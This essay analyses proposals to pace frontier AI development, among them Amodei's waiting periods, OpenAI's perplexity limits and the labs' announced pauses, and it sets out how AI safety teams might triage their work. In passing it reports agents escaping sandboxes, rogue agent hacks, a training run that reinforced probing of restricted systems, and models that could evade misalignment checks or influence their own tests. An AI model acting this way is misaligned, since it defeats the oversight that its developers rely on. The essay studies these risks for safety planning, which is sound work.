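Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work has time to catch up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more strictly as controlling when developers in one country, or in the whole world, build AIs above a specified level of capability. By that definition, a lab that slows down while its rivals carry on has not paced the frontier.

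| Measure | What stops | What continues | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing entirely | Training, at a slower rate | New risks arrive more slowly |
| Pause | Some or all training, until a date or condition | Use of existing models | The team can work on its backlog until training resumes |
| Ban | Training above some limit, indefinitely | Everything below the limit | Risks above the limit never arrive, if the ban holds |
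| Delayed release | Public access to a finished model | Training, and the lab's own use of the model | The team has longer to prepare for public misuse, but internal risks remain |

These can overlap, since a law that required a short pause before each new generation of models would be a form of pacing. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier GovAI paper, describes four ways to organize pauses that begin when a model fails a safety test. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, follow the decision of a single auditor, or be required to pause by law. They would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

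Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos by four months, according to Constantin (2026) in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. During a delay like that, the lab can still use the model to build the next one.

### Warnings from inside the labs

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

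The next month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but it did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some signatories went further elsewhere. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

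By September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs at a company meeting. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to security disclosures, resignations and warnings from former researchers. Jacob Coxon's resignation was one of that autumn's warnings from insiders, and Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied to it. In late November, Axios reported on staff doubts about releasing the labs' most capable internal models.

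Insiders have used models that outsiders have never seen, so their alarm should be taken seriously. But staff who sign letters or talk to reporters are not a random sample, and nobody has published a survey showing how common their views are.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face attack, which might have been catastrophic if a more capable group of agents had carried it out. The other was that AI progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks that, left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models.

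Others called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks a slowdown then would have achieved little because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of the day couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment succeeds and fails. Amodei believes labs could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two to spend on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability. The public would also have more time to decide how to use the technology.

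Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

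Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The embedded evaluators check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that, in the company's long risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators reduce that problem but don't remove it, since Anthropic can still require some redactions.

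Outside evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but without them a lab has no good way to prove to a rival that it has stopped a training run. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's commitment on September 12 in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and METR staff began work inside Anthropic the following month. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since encouraged similar steps across the industry. According to Altman, labs also agreed under the Accord to establish standards and best practices for safety. That agreement could lead to a limit on the pace of development, but it doesn't set one yet.

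### The November sequel

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for US legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test frontier models.
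3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
5. **Pacing.** The government blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

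The last two would limit speed most directly. With a 90-day waiting period before each generation of models can help build the next, a company can complete at most about four generations a year, however fast its research becomes. With a 14-day wait, the maximum is 26, which would not slow companies much now but could matter if AI began to produce new generations in weeks.

Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because its benefits are large.

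Anthropic also acted on its own. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to projects such as alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026), and will try a 14-day waiting period of its own (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). These steps go further than its own policy requires, since it dropped its general promise to pause in February.

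### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Any limit on capability needs a way to measure it. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. As the model reads, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

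loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measures the loss after pretraining on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of the results.

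| Point in OpenAI's data | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki does not know what those further abilities will be. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity because most other training methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Labs would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the current monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would then set further limits in the same way.

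Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's sequel. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would enforce it, or what the penalty for breaking it would be.

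The labs may not have long to fill these gaps. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over computing power as the basis for a limit, because it would also reflect pretraining improvements that don't require more chips. Labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and a METR employee writing in a personal capacity thinks such gains explain much of the recent acceleration.

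### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why it can't be compared with OpenAI's. Each company tests on its own code. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, had already raised this problem, noting that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word.

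Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. One divides the passage into 130 tokens, for a loss of 0.70 per token. The other divides it into 140, for a loss of 0.65. If labs had to stop when loss per token fell below 0.68, only the second lab would have to stop, though neither model is better. Labs could fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters and testing on the same private text, which an outside evaluator could keep.

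Kaplan's other objection, that perplexity measures only pretraining while models also gain abilities from reinforcement learning, is harder to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss near 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed almost all the progress from models that reason before they answer.

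Kaplan also warns that if labs are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is plausible, given Anthropic's flawed practice tasks and the OpenAI training run that reinforced attempts to probe restricted systems. A poorly chosen limit might therefore slow capabilities somewhat but make alignment worse.

Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for a second limit that covers reinforcement learning, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Until there is, perplexity is more useful for tracking progress than for capping it. Publishing the scores was still valuable, because outsiders can now see the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining for themselves.

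### What has slowed so far

Four of the autumn's announcements describe training that a company stopped or postponed. Others are promises or only give outsiders more information.

| Measure | Announced | Type | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest planned runs for longer | August | Reduction in speed | The Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra's cyber abilities |
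| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models for several weeks | Around September 1 | Reduction in speed | Incidents reported in late July |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | September | Transparency | Amodei's pacing plan |
| OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores | November | Transparency | Pachocki's proposal |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models in September | November | Reduction in speed | An agent that escaped its sandbox |
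| Anthropic postpones pretraining from November to January | November | Reduction in speed | A stricter internal standard |
| Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period | November | Promise | Amodei's legislative proposals |
| OpenAI proposes common limits | November | Proposal | Concern about losing control of superintelligence |

Three of the four reductions followed security incidents. OpenAI explained the August reduction in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller-scale training continued. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic's pause in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. These were real slowdowns, but they were responses to failures. Only the pretraining delay fits Amodei's idea of slowing down before something goes wrong.

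The delay may also be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computing power to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them report how it used its chips over those weeks.

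Even if the delay is genuine, it probably changes little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The six-week delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated. These forecasts are uncertain, but they suggest that the waiting period, the least noticed of Anthropic's measures, could slow progress more than the widely reported six-week delay.

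The earlier growth model gives a similar result. Suppose e is 1, a safety team doubles its capacity every year, and capability stands still for six weeks. The team's capacity would grow by about 8% in that time. Once progress resumed at its old speed, growth in the required work would cancel that gain in less than three weeks. Moving more than 100 people to safety projects could easily matter more, because they can keep working after January.

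Meanwhile, releases continued. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the same month it paused training of its most capable models, and released GPT-6.2 in November. Anthropic's delay does not affect the models it already sells. OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan that autumn, but it did so because Astra was straining its computing capacity, not for safety reasons.

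No public measure of capability shows a slowdown yet. That isn't strong evidence that the delays failed, because METR's latest figures cover models that labs had mostly trained before the delays. Any effect of Anthropic's delay would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

### Rivals and China

Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

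Investors seemed unworried by Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have helped. We can't infer much from one day's trading about what a longer slowdown would cost, but it is some evidence that investors don't always punish delays.

An enforceable rule for all US labs would remove much of this pressure at home, but competition with China is harder to address. Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment would use up all of it, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

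Amodei's answer is to maintain export controls on advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety. In *Part 2*, he welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This is a good answer to anyone who opposes a delay of a few weeks, but it works for a two-year delay only if the controls hold Chinese labs back much more than they have so far or the two governments reach an agreement.

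### What a delay would cost

Amodei takes the lost benefits seriously. In the September essay, Amodei writes about losing a father to a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If so, many people would die because of a year's delay.

Whether a delay is worth the lost benefits depends on how much it reduces the risk. If a catastrophe would wipe out the equivalent of 50 years of AI's benefits, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/50, or two percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% may well believe that a year of careful work could achieve this, but someone who puts it at 1% should reject the delay, because even eliminating the risk would not be enough. The calculation also leaves out who bears the losses, such as patients who die during the delay and gain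 nothing from a safer future.

Labs can pace development without withholding benefits that already exist, though. Doctors and scientists can keep using current models while labs take longer to develop new ones, and a lab can delay the use of a model for AI research without delaying its use in medicine. Amodei's waiting period would apply only to work on improving AI.

### Whether labs would use the time well

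Amodei asked what the labs would have done with extra time in 2023, and the same question applies to any slowdown now. The best evidence that they have something useful to do is Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its practice tasks, which gave it time to find the faulty ones. The company now aims to use the pretraining delay to improve alignment and the security of model weights. The security work is fairly easy to define and check, but it is much harder to tell whether alignment has improved enough, for the reasons that trouble METR's reviewers.

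Amodei may also be too dismissive of a slowdown in 2023. Besides running alignment experiments, people could have used the time to start on the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development that signatories of the employees' letter were still asking for in July 2026. Much of that work, such as arranging outside access to labs and writing rules for reporting incidents, does not require powerful models.

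### Agreements between competitors

Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. A pact among the leading labs to delay new models could look much like one of these agreements. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

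A lab can delay its own training or publish its own scores without this problem. The problem arises when labs promise each other to stop at a common limit, as OpenAI proposes. The legal requirement avoids it best of the four arrangements in *Coordinated Pausing*, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal. This is a good reason to prefer Amodei's legislation to a private agreement, although Congress may act too slowly given the labs' current rate of progress.

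### The AI Futures Project's response

Lifland welcomes most of Amodei's proposals but considers them far too weak. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-to-90-day waiting period starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model.

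Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The project therefore wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, US labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing, and the United States would try to slow China down.

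Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks a year or two of good work would reduce the risk greatly and that the right choices can make it very small. Lifland does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Neither can show convincingly that he is right. Known methods have made recent models behave better, which gives Amodei some support, but nobody has tested those methods on models much more capable than today's. Since the US lead is shorter than even Amodei's year or two, Lifland's case for an international agreement doesn't depend on the most pessimistic view of alignment.

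They also differ on how to slow down. Amodei would block models that cross a capability threshold without adequate safety improvements. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research and development. Amodei's approach slows only the developers that have not made their models safe enough, so it rewards good safety work. But it requires someone to judge each model's safety, and Lifland expects those judgments to be contested given the current state of risk assessment. METR and Anthropic have spent months disagreeing about a single threshold. Officials could enforce a cap without resolving such disputes, because they can count chips. However, a cap would slow careful and careless labs alike, and its effect would weaken as researchers learned to do more with the same chips.

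## How to plan when not all safety work can be done

Amodei's waiting period and the AI Futures Project's cap are still proposals, and the delays labs have announced last only weeks. Unless development slows much more, a safety team that is short of capacity has to decide in advance which work to leave undone. In addition to the tasks and dates in an ordinary plan, a triage plan needs a rule for ranking the tasks and an account of what happens to those the team won't reach.

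### Ranking the work

A sensible rule is to start with the work that removes the most expected risk per researcher-week, meaning one week of one researcher's time:

priority = (chance of harm × size of harm × share prevented) / researcher-weeks

If a harm has a 2% chance of happening and a size of 500 on some agreed scale, and 20 weeks of work would prevent 30% of it, that work removes 3 units of risk, or 0.15 a week. Another harm has a 10% chance and a size of 50, and 40 weeks of work would prevent 80% of it. That work removes 4 units but only 0.1 a week, so the team should start with the rarer harm. A test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result, so its priority is zero if managers would launch the model whatever the result.

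The rule can badly undervalue work to prevent irreversible harm. If a broken filter causes one unit of harm a day and staff repair it in five days, it causes five units in total. If thieves copy a model's weights, they can keep using them, and the same daily harm adds up to more than 1,000 units in three years. The team should therefore count all the harm a failure would cause until someone can stop it.

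For a catastrophe from which society could not recover, even that may be too little. Some industries set a ceiling on such risks instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda led from Oxford, gives two examples. In U.S. aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. A safety team could likewise bring each irreversible risk under a ceiling first and rank only the remaining work by priority, but it would have to set the ceiling without a long record of accidents like aviation's.

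The basic rule also needs correcting for deadlines. A security upgrade might remove 6 units of risk before training starts but only 1 afterwards, because someone could already have stolen the model. A monitoring upgrade that takes just as long might remove 8 units this quarter or 7 next quarter. Monitoring ranks higher under the basic rule, but doing it first removes 9 units in total, while doing security first removes 13. The team should rank such tasks by how much risk reduction it would lose by delaying each one.

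Estimates for new dangers may also be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so investigating before committing to a project is often worthwhile. A 40-week project with an 80% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of removing 50 units removes 10 units on average, or 0.25 a week. If a four-week study could show in advance whether the project would be useful, the team would spend an average of only 12 weeks, including the study, to remove the same 10 units, which is more than 0.8 a week. Few studies of misalignment are that conclusive, but even a rough one can save a lot of time.

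Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of danger or to allocate resources. A triage rule uses scores for both purposes. They describe a method, common in climate and disaster planning, of testing each option against many plausible futures. A safety team could recalculate its ranking with each estimate ten times higher and ten times lower, and rely only on the parts of the ranking that stay the same.

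### An example with five tasks

The following team has 100 researcher-weeks each quarter. Tasks A to D come back every quarter because new models keep arriving. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Task | Researcher-weeks | Units of risk removed | Units per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: test for dangerous abilities | 40 | 8 | 0.2 |
| B: attack the lab's own safeguards | 30 | 9 | 0.3 |
| C: review records of agents' work | 30 | 3 | 0.1 |
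| D: test for sabotage of safety research | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| E: build tools that halve the cost of A to D from the next quarter | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Tasks A to D would take 150 weeks. The team does B and A first, which leaves 30 weeks, enough for C but not D. The team removes 20 units of risk. In medical triage, D would get the black tag. The same needs return each quarter, so the team never gets to D.

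E ranks last because it removes no risk when the team does it. If the team does E anyway, it has 60 weeks left and can remove at most 12 units of risk, by doing B and C. From then on, A to D take only 75 weeks a quarter, so the team can do all of them, removing 25 units of risk each quarter with 25 weeks to spare.

| Quarters completed | Total units removed without E | Total units removed with E |
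|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 37 |
| 3 | 60 | 62 |
| 4 | 80 | 87 |

A manager would choose E when planning nine months ahead, but not six. The choice also depends on the ceiling for irreversible risks. If A covers a risk above that ceiling, the team cannot drop A to make room for E. The team would then remove only 8 units in the first quarter, and E would not yield a net benefit until the fourth.

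E also has to stay useful for two quarters after the team finishes it. At METR's estimated growth rate, models' time horizons would roughly triple in that time. If new models made the tools obsolete after one quarter, E would never make up for the time spent building it. A team that rebuilt the tools every other quarter would remove an average of 18.5 units a quarter, less than the 20 it could remove without them. Leaving out C would free enough time to build the next set while the current one still worked. The team would then remove 22 units in each quarter after the first, and its total would pass the original plan's in the sixth. But it would have to know what the next models would require before those models existed.

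Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its practice tasks was an investment like E.

### Why urgent work crowds out early work

Many organizations turn down investments like E for years, even when they would be worthwhile. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) draws on more than five years of research at large U.S. manufacturers to explain why. Managers there often moved developers from next year's product to rescue this year's. The researchers call this firefighting, the unplanned use of staff to fix problems that appear late in development.

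A rescue usually works. But next year's product then reaches the design stage without some of its early work, such as finding out what customers need. It therefore has more faults, and managers take people from the following year's product to fix them. Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, models the link between years like this:

error rate = a + b × (1 − share of early work done the year before)

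Here a is the rate of errors that early work cannot prevent, and b is the rate of errors that it can prevent. Staff redo each faulty task until it is right, so D design tasks become D / (1 − error rate) tasks in total.

In the model, two identical teams can end up in very different states. In an illustrative case, each can do 100 tasks a year and faces 20 early tasks and 60 design tasks, with a at 20% and b at 30%. A team that has done all its early work must do 60 / 0.8 = 75 design tasks plus the 20 early tasks for the next product, for a total of 95. A team that has done none must do 60 / 0.5 = 120 design tasks, which is already more than the 100 it can do.

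| Early work done in the first year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 13% | None |

The tipping point for these teams is about 61%. Above it they recover, and below it they stop doing early work altogether. Raising capacity from 100 tasks to 110 lowers the tipping point to about 23%, so a little spare capacity lets a team recover from much larger shocks. A team with capacity above 120 always recovers, and one with capacity below 95 always declines.

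The researchers' simulation shows that a temporary overload can do permanent damage. A team recovered from a single year with 20% more work but never recovered from a year with 25% more, even though its workload then returned to normal. The exact percentages depend on the settings the researchers chose, so a lab can't use them as safe limits.

Managers seldom learn to avoid this because they see the benefit of a rescue at once, while the harm appears a year later in a different product. People made the same mistake in experiments, where some let their own headquarters burn down while managing a simulated forest fire and others destroyed a simulated fishery by overfishing. Many firms also promote engineers who save troubled projects, but few reward those who prevent the trouble. When performance falls, managers tend to blame the staff and demand more detailed reports, which leaves even less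 time for early work.

### How well the comparison fits safety teams

Safety teams also prioritize the next launch. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyze results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could have used that access to influence its own tests. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Like the manufacturers with their products, staff solved an urgent problem in a way that could make later evaluations less reliable.

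Most of the differences between safety teams and the manufacturers make the safety teams' position worse. The manufacturers launched products once a year, whereas *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the system card, says Anthropic's releases are a month or two apart. A decline that took a manufacturer three years might take a lab a few months. In the model, the workload also returns to normal after a shock, but a safety team's workload keeps growing, so this year's slack may be gone next year.

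Faults are also harder to see in AI safety than in product development. A badly designed motorcycle fails in the prototype stage, but Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for months, so a safety team could stop doing early work and still appear to be coping. There is good evidence that early work pays off in product development, but some alignment research will lead nowhere, and a team should not assume that every long-term project is like task E.

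Repenning and colleagues also found that several popular remedies fail, including two that resemble triage. One is to fix only the important faults. In *Why Firefighting Is Never Enough*, Black and Repenning studied how poor allocation of staff persists from project to project, and their analysis suggests that partial fixes rarely help for long, because the remaining faults annoy customers and put more pressure on the next version. Safety teams therefore have reason to ask whether each neglected risk will create more work later. An untested tendency to break out of sandboxes probably will, because the lab will have to investigate the incidents.

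Giving an overloaded team new tools also fails, because the team doesn't have time to learn them. Task E therefore helps only if the team openly drops other work to make room for it.

Postponing a single troubled product fails as well. The product keeps using staff, and the following year the firm has two products to finish instead of one. Skipping a whole year's launch works much better. In the numerical example, the team that had stopped doing early work could use the free year to finish all 20 early tasks, and would then need to do only 95 tasks a year. A lab could get the same relief by pacing development, but not by delaying one release while it starts training the next model on schedule.

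### Plans for a shortage of time

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) as a personal view of what a lab like Anthropic would have to accomplish. It divides the work into three periods. In the first, the lab prepares while its models still can't replace remote workers. In the second, models of roughly human ability do much of the safety research. In the third, models are broadly superhuman.

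Bowman calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the first period, subject to safety limits, because he thinks a lab without frontier models would lose most of its opportunity to contribute. He also suggests that the lab draft a few best-guess safety cases and rank research projects by how likely each is to contribute to one of them. The lab then wouldn't need to measure harm in units, but it would give little attention to a danger that none of the drafts covers.

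In *The Checklist*, Bowman accepts some risk of misalignment in the early periods because staff would probably catch bad behavior before it became a global catastrophe. The plan fails if AI-assisted research suddenly accelerates and superhuman models arrive before the lab has finished preparing. Bowman expected many of the first period's tasks to run late. The plan's top priority, staying at the frontier, makes delays more likely because it keeps giving the safety team new models to assess.

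Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay that Bowman also wrote, assumes that researchers will not understand alignment thoroughly in time. The lab would build about half a dozen largely independent checks for misalignment. When one found a problem, staff would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. With this plan, the lab would largely give up the ability to argue from principle, with high confidence, that a model is safe.

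Repeated attempts are a weakness of this plan, because a model may eventually pass by evading the checks. A pass is also weaker evidence of alignment when alignment is harder to achieve. Suppose the checks catch 90% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 9% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If 90% of attempts do, the figure is about 47%. A lab that has had to retrain many times should suspect it is in the second situation. The essay tells labs to change plans if they keep failing in consistent ways, but doesn't set a number of attempts.

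The plan could also fail if a warning sign is ambiguous, or if models become good enough at reasoning about safety to evade all the checks at once. Even when a check works, a lab may not change course in time, as Anthropic's break-ins showed.

Ziosi and colleagues sort unsolved problems by stage of risk management, by who should work on them and by type, but they don't offer a schedule or decide what to do first. Some problems persist because researchers disagree about methods, some because established risk management doesn't fit frontier AI, and some because organizations haven't applied methods that experts already accept. These distinctions are useful for triage because a lab can estimate the labor needed to apply a known method much better than the time needed to discover a new one.

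The agenda does not propose solutions, so it achieves nothing unless the organizations it names work on the problems. It also casts doubt on Bowman's way of ranking research. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and a safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has identified. A lab that ranked all its work by its safety cases could overestimate how safe it was.

### What a triage plan should state

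The firefighting research and these three documents suggest that a triage plan should contain five things. The entries below are for the team in the worked example, in the quarter when it builds its tools.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Risks left untreated | A (8 units) this quarter, and D (5 units) until the tools are ready |
| Who accepted them | The chief executive and a named board member, with the date |
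| Protected long-term work | E, for 40 weeks, which nobody may reassign without the same signatures |
| Condition for leaving triage | The team finishes A to D in two consecutive quarters with at least 10 weeks to spare |
| Condition for stopping development | D is still undone after three quarters, or an irreversible risk exceeds its ceiling |

The list of untreated risks should cover models that only the lab's own staff use, since, as Gioino reported, these often run without important safeguards. If a lab has decided to omit those safeguards, the plan should record that decision and when the lab will review it.

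The person who accepts a risk should have power over the launch date and the budget, since these determine how much the safety team can do. For Opus 4.6, three teams tested for dangerous abilities, a separate team criticized their report, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the final decision about the model's safety level. Responsibility was clear, but the chief executive also has to answer for the company's commercial results. *The Checklist* makes the board ultimately responsible for such decisions, with help from outside partners. Aviation goes further, because a regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

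Long-term work needs strict protection because managers under pressure will use any discretion they have. Repenning and colleagues recommend allowing only a fixed number of projects into the design stage and canceling any whose early work is unfinished. They think a more flexible rule would probably erode.

The condition for leaving triage should reflect how the team works now. Repenning warns that senior managers often plan as if their process were already running well. In the earlier numerical example, a team that has stopped doing early work needs to do 120 tasks a year but can do only 100, so it won't recover. A manager might wrongly expect it to recover because a healthy team needs to do only 95.

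The plan also needs a condition for stopping development, because triage makes sense only if the surge will end. As Barnes argues, the lab should apply this condition before a training run starts. The lab also has to prepare for a pause. Bowman argues that preparation could determine whether the damage to a company's finances and morale is recoverable or fatal. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that the tools for pacing the whole frontier don't exist yet, but a lab can stop its own training without them.

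### Whether the plan would become paperwork

Critics could fairly object that a list doesn't make anyone safer. Ziosi and colleagues note that documentation does not reduce risk directly. When developers publish descriptions of their models, the sections on limitations and evaluation are among those they most often leave blank. Only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to a visible response.

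A triage plan would also take time from people who have little to spare. In the numerical example, a healthy team has room for only five more tasks a year, so six tasks' worth of reporting would push it into permanent decline. Bowman also warns that safety policies with too much detail too early can lead to "needless costly busywork". A signed list might make a risk easier to accept, because everyone could claim to have followed the procedure.

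A lab with too little capacity leaves risks untreated whether or not anyone writes them down. Repenning and colleagues observe that organizations cancel and postpone projects all the time, but usually through the daily choices of developers and project leaders, and only after spending a great deal on them. With a written plan, the choice goes to someone who can hire more people, move the launch or refuse to accept the risk.

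For that to work, the plan should fit on about a page, and each entry should require someone to do something by a certain date. *The Checklist* suggests checking the wording with what Bowman calls the LeCun Test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A policy passes if it would make another lab that adopted it behave safely, or at least make that lab's failure obvious, even with someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense. That person could comply with "We will continue to monitor sabotage risk" while doing almost nothing, so this wording fails. "No new training run starts until D is finished" passes, because outsiders could see whether the lab had broken it.

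After a year, the lab should check whether any entry has changed a launch date, a budget or someone's assignment. If none has, the critics are right about that plan, and the team would do better to spend the time on task D.
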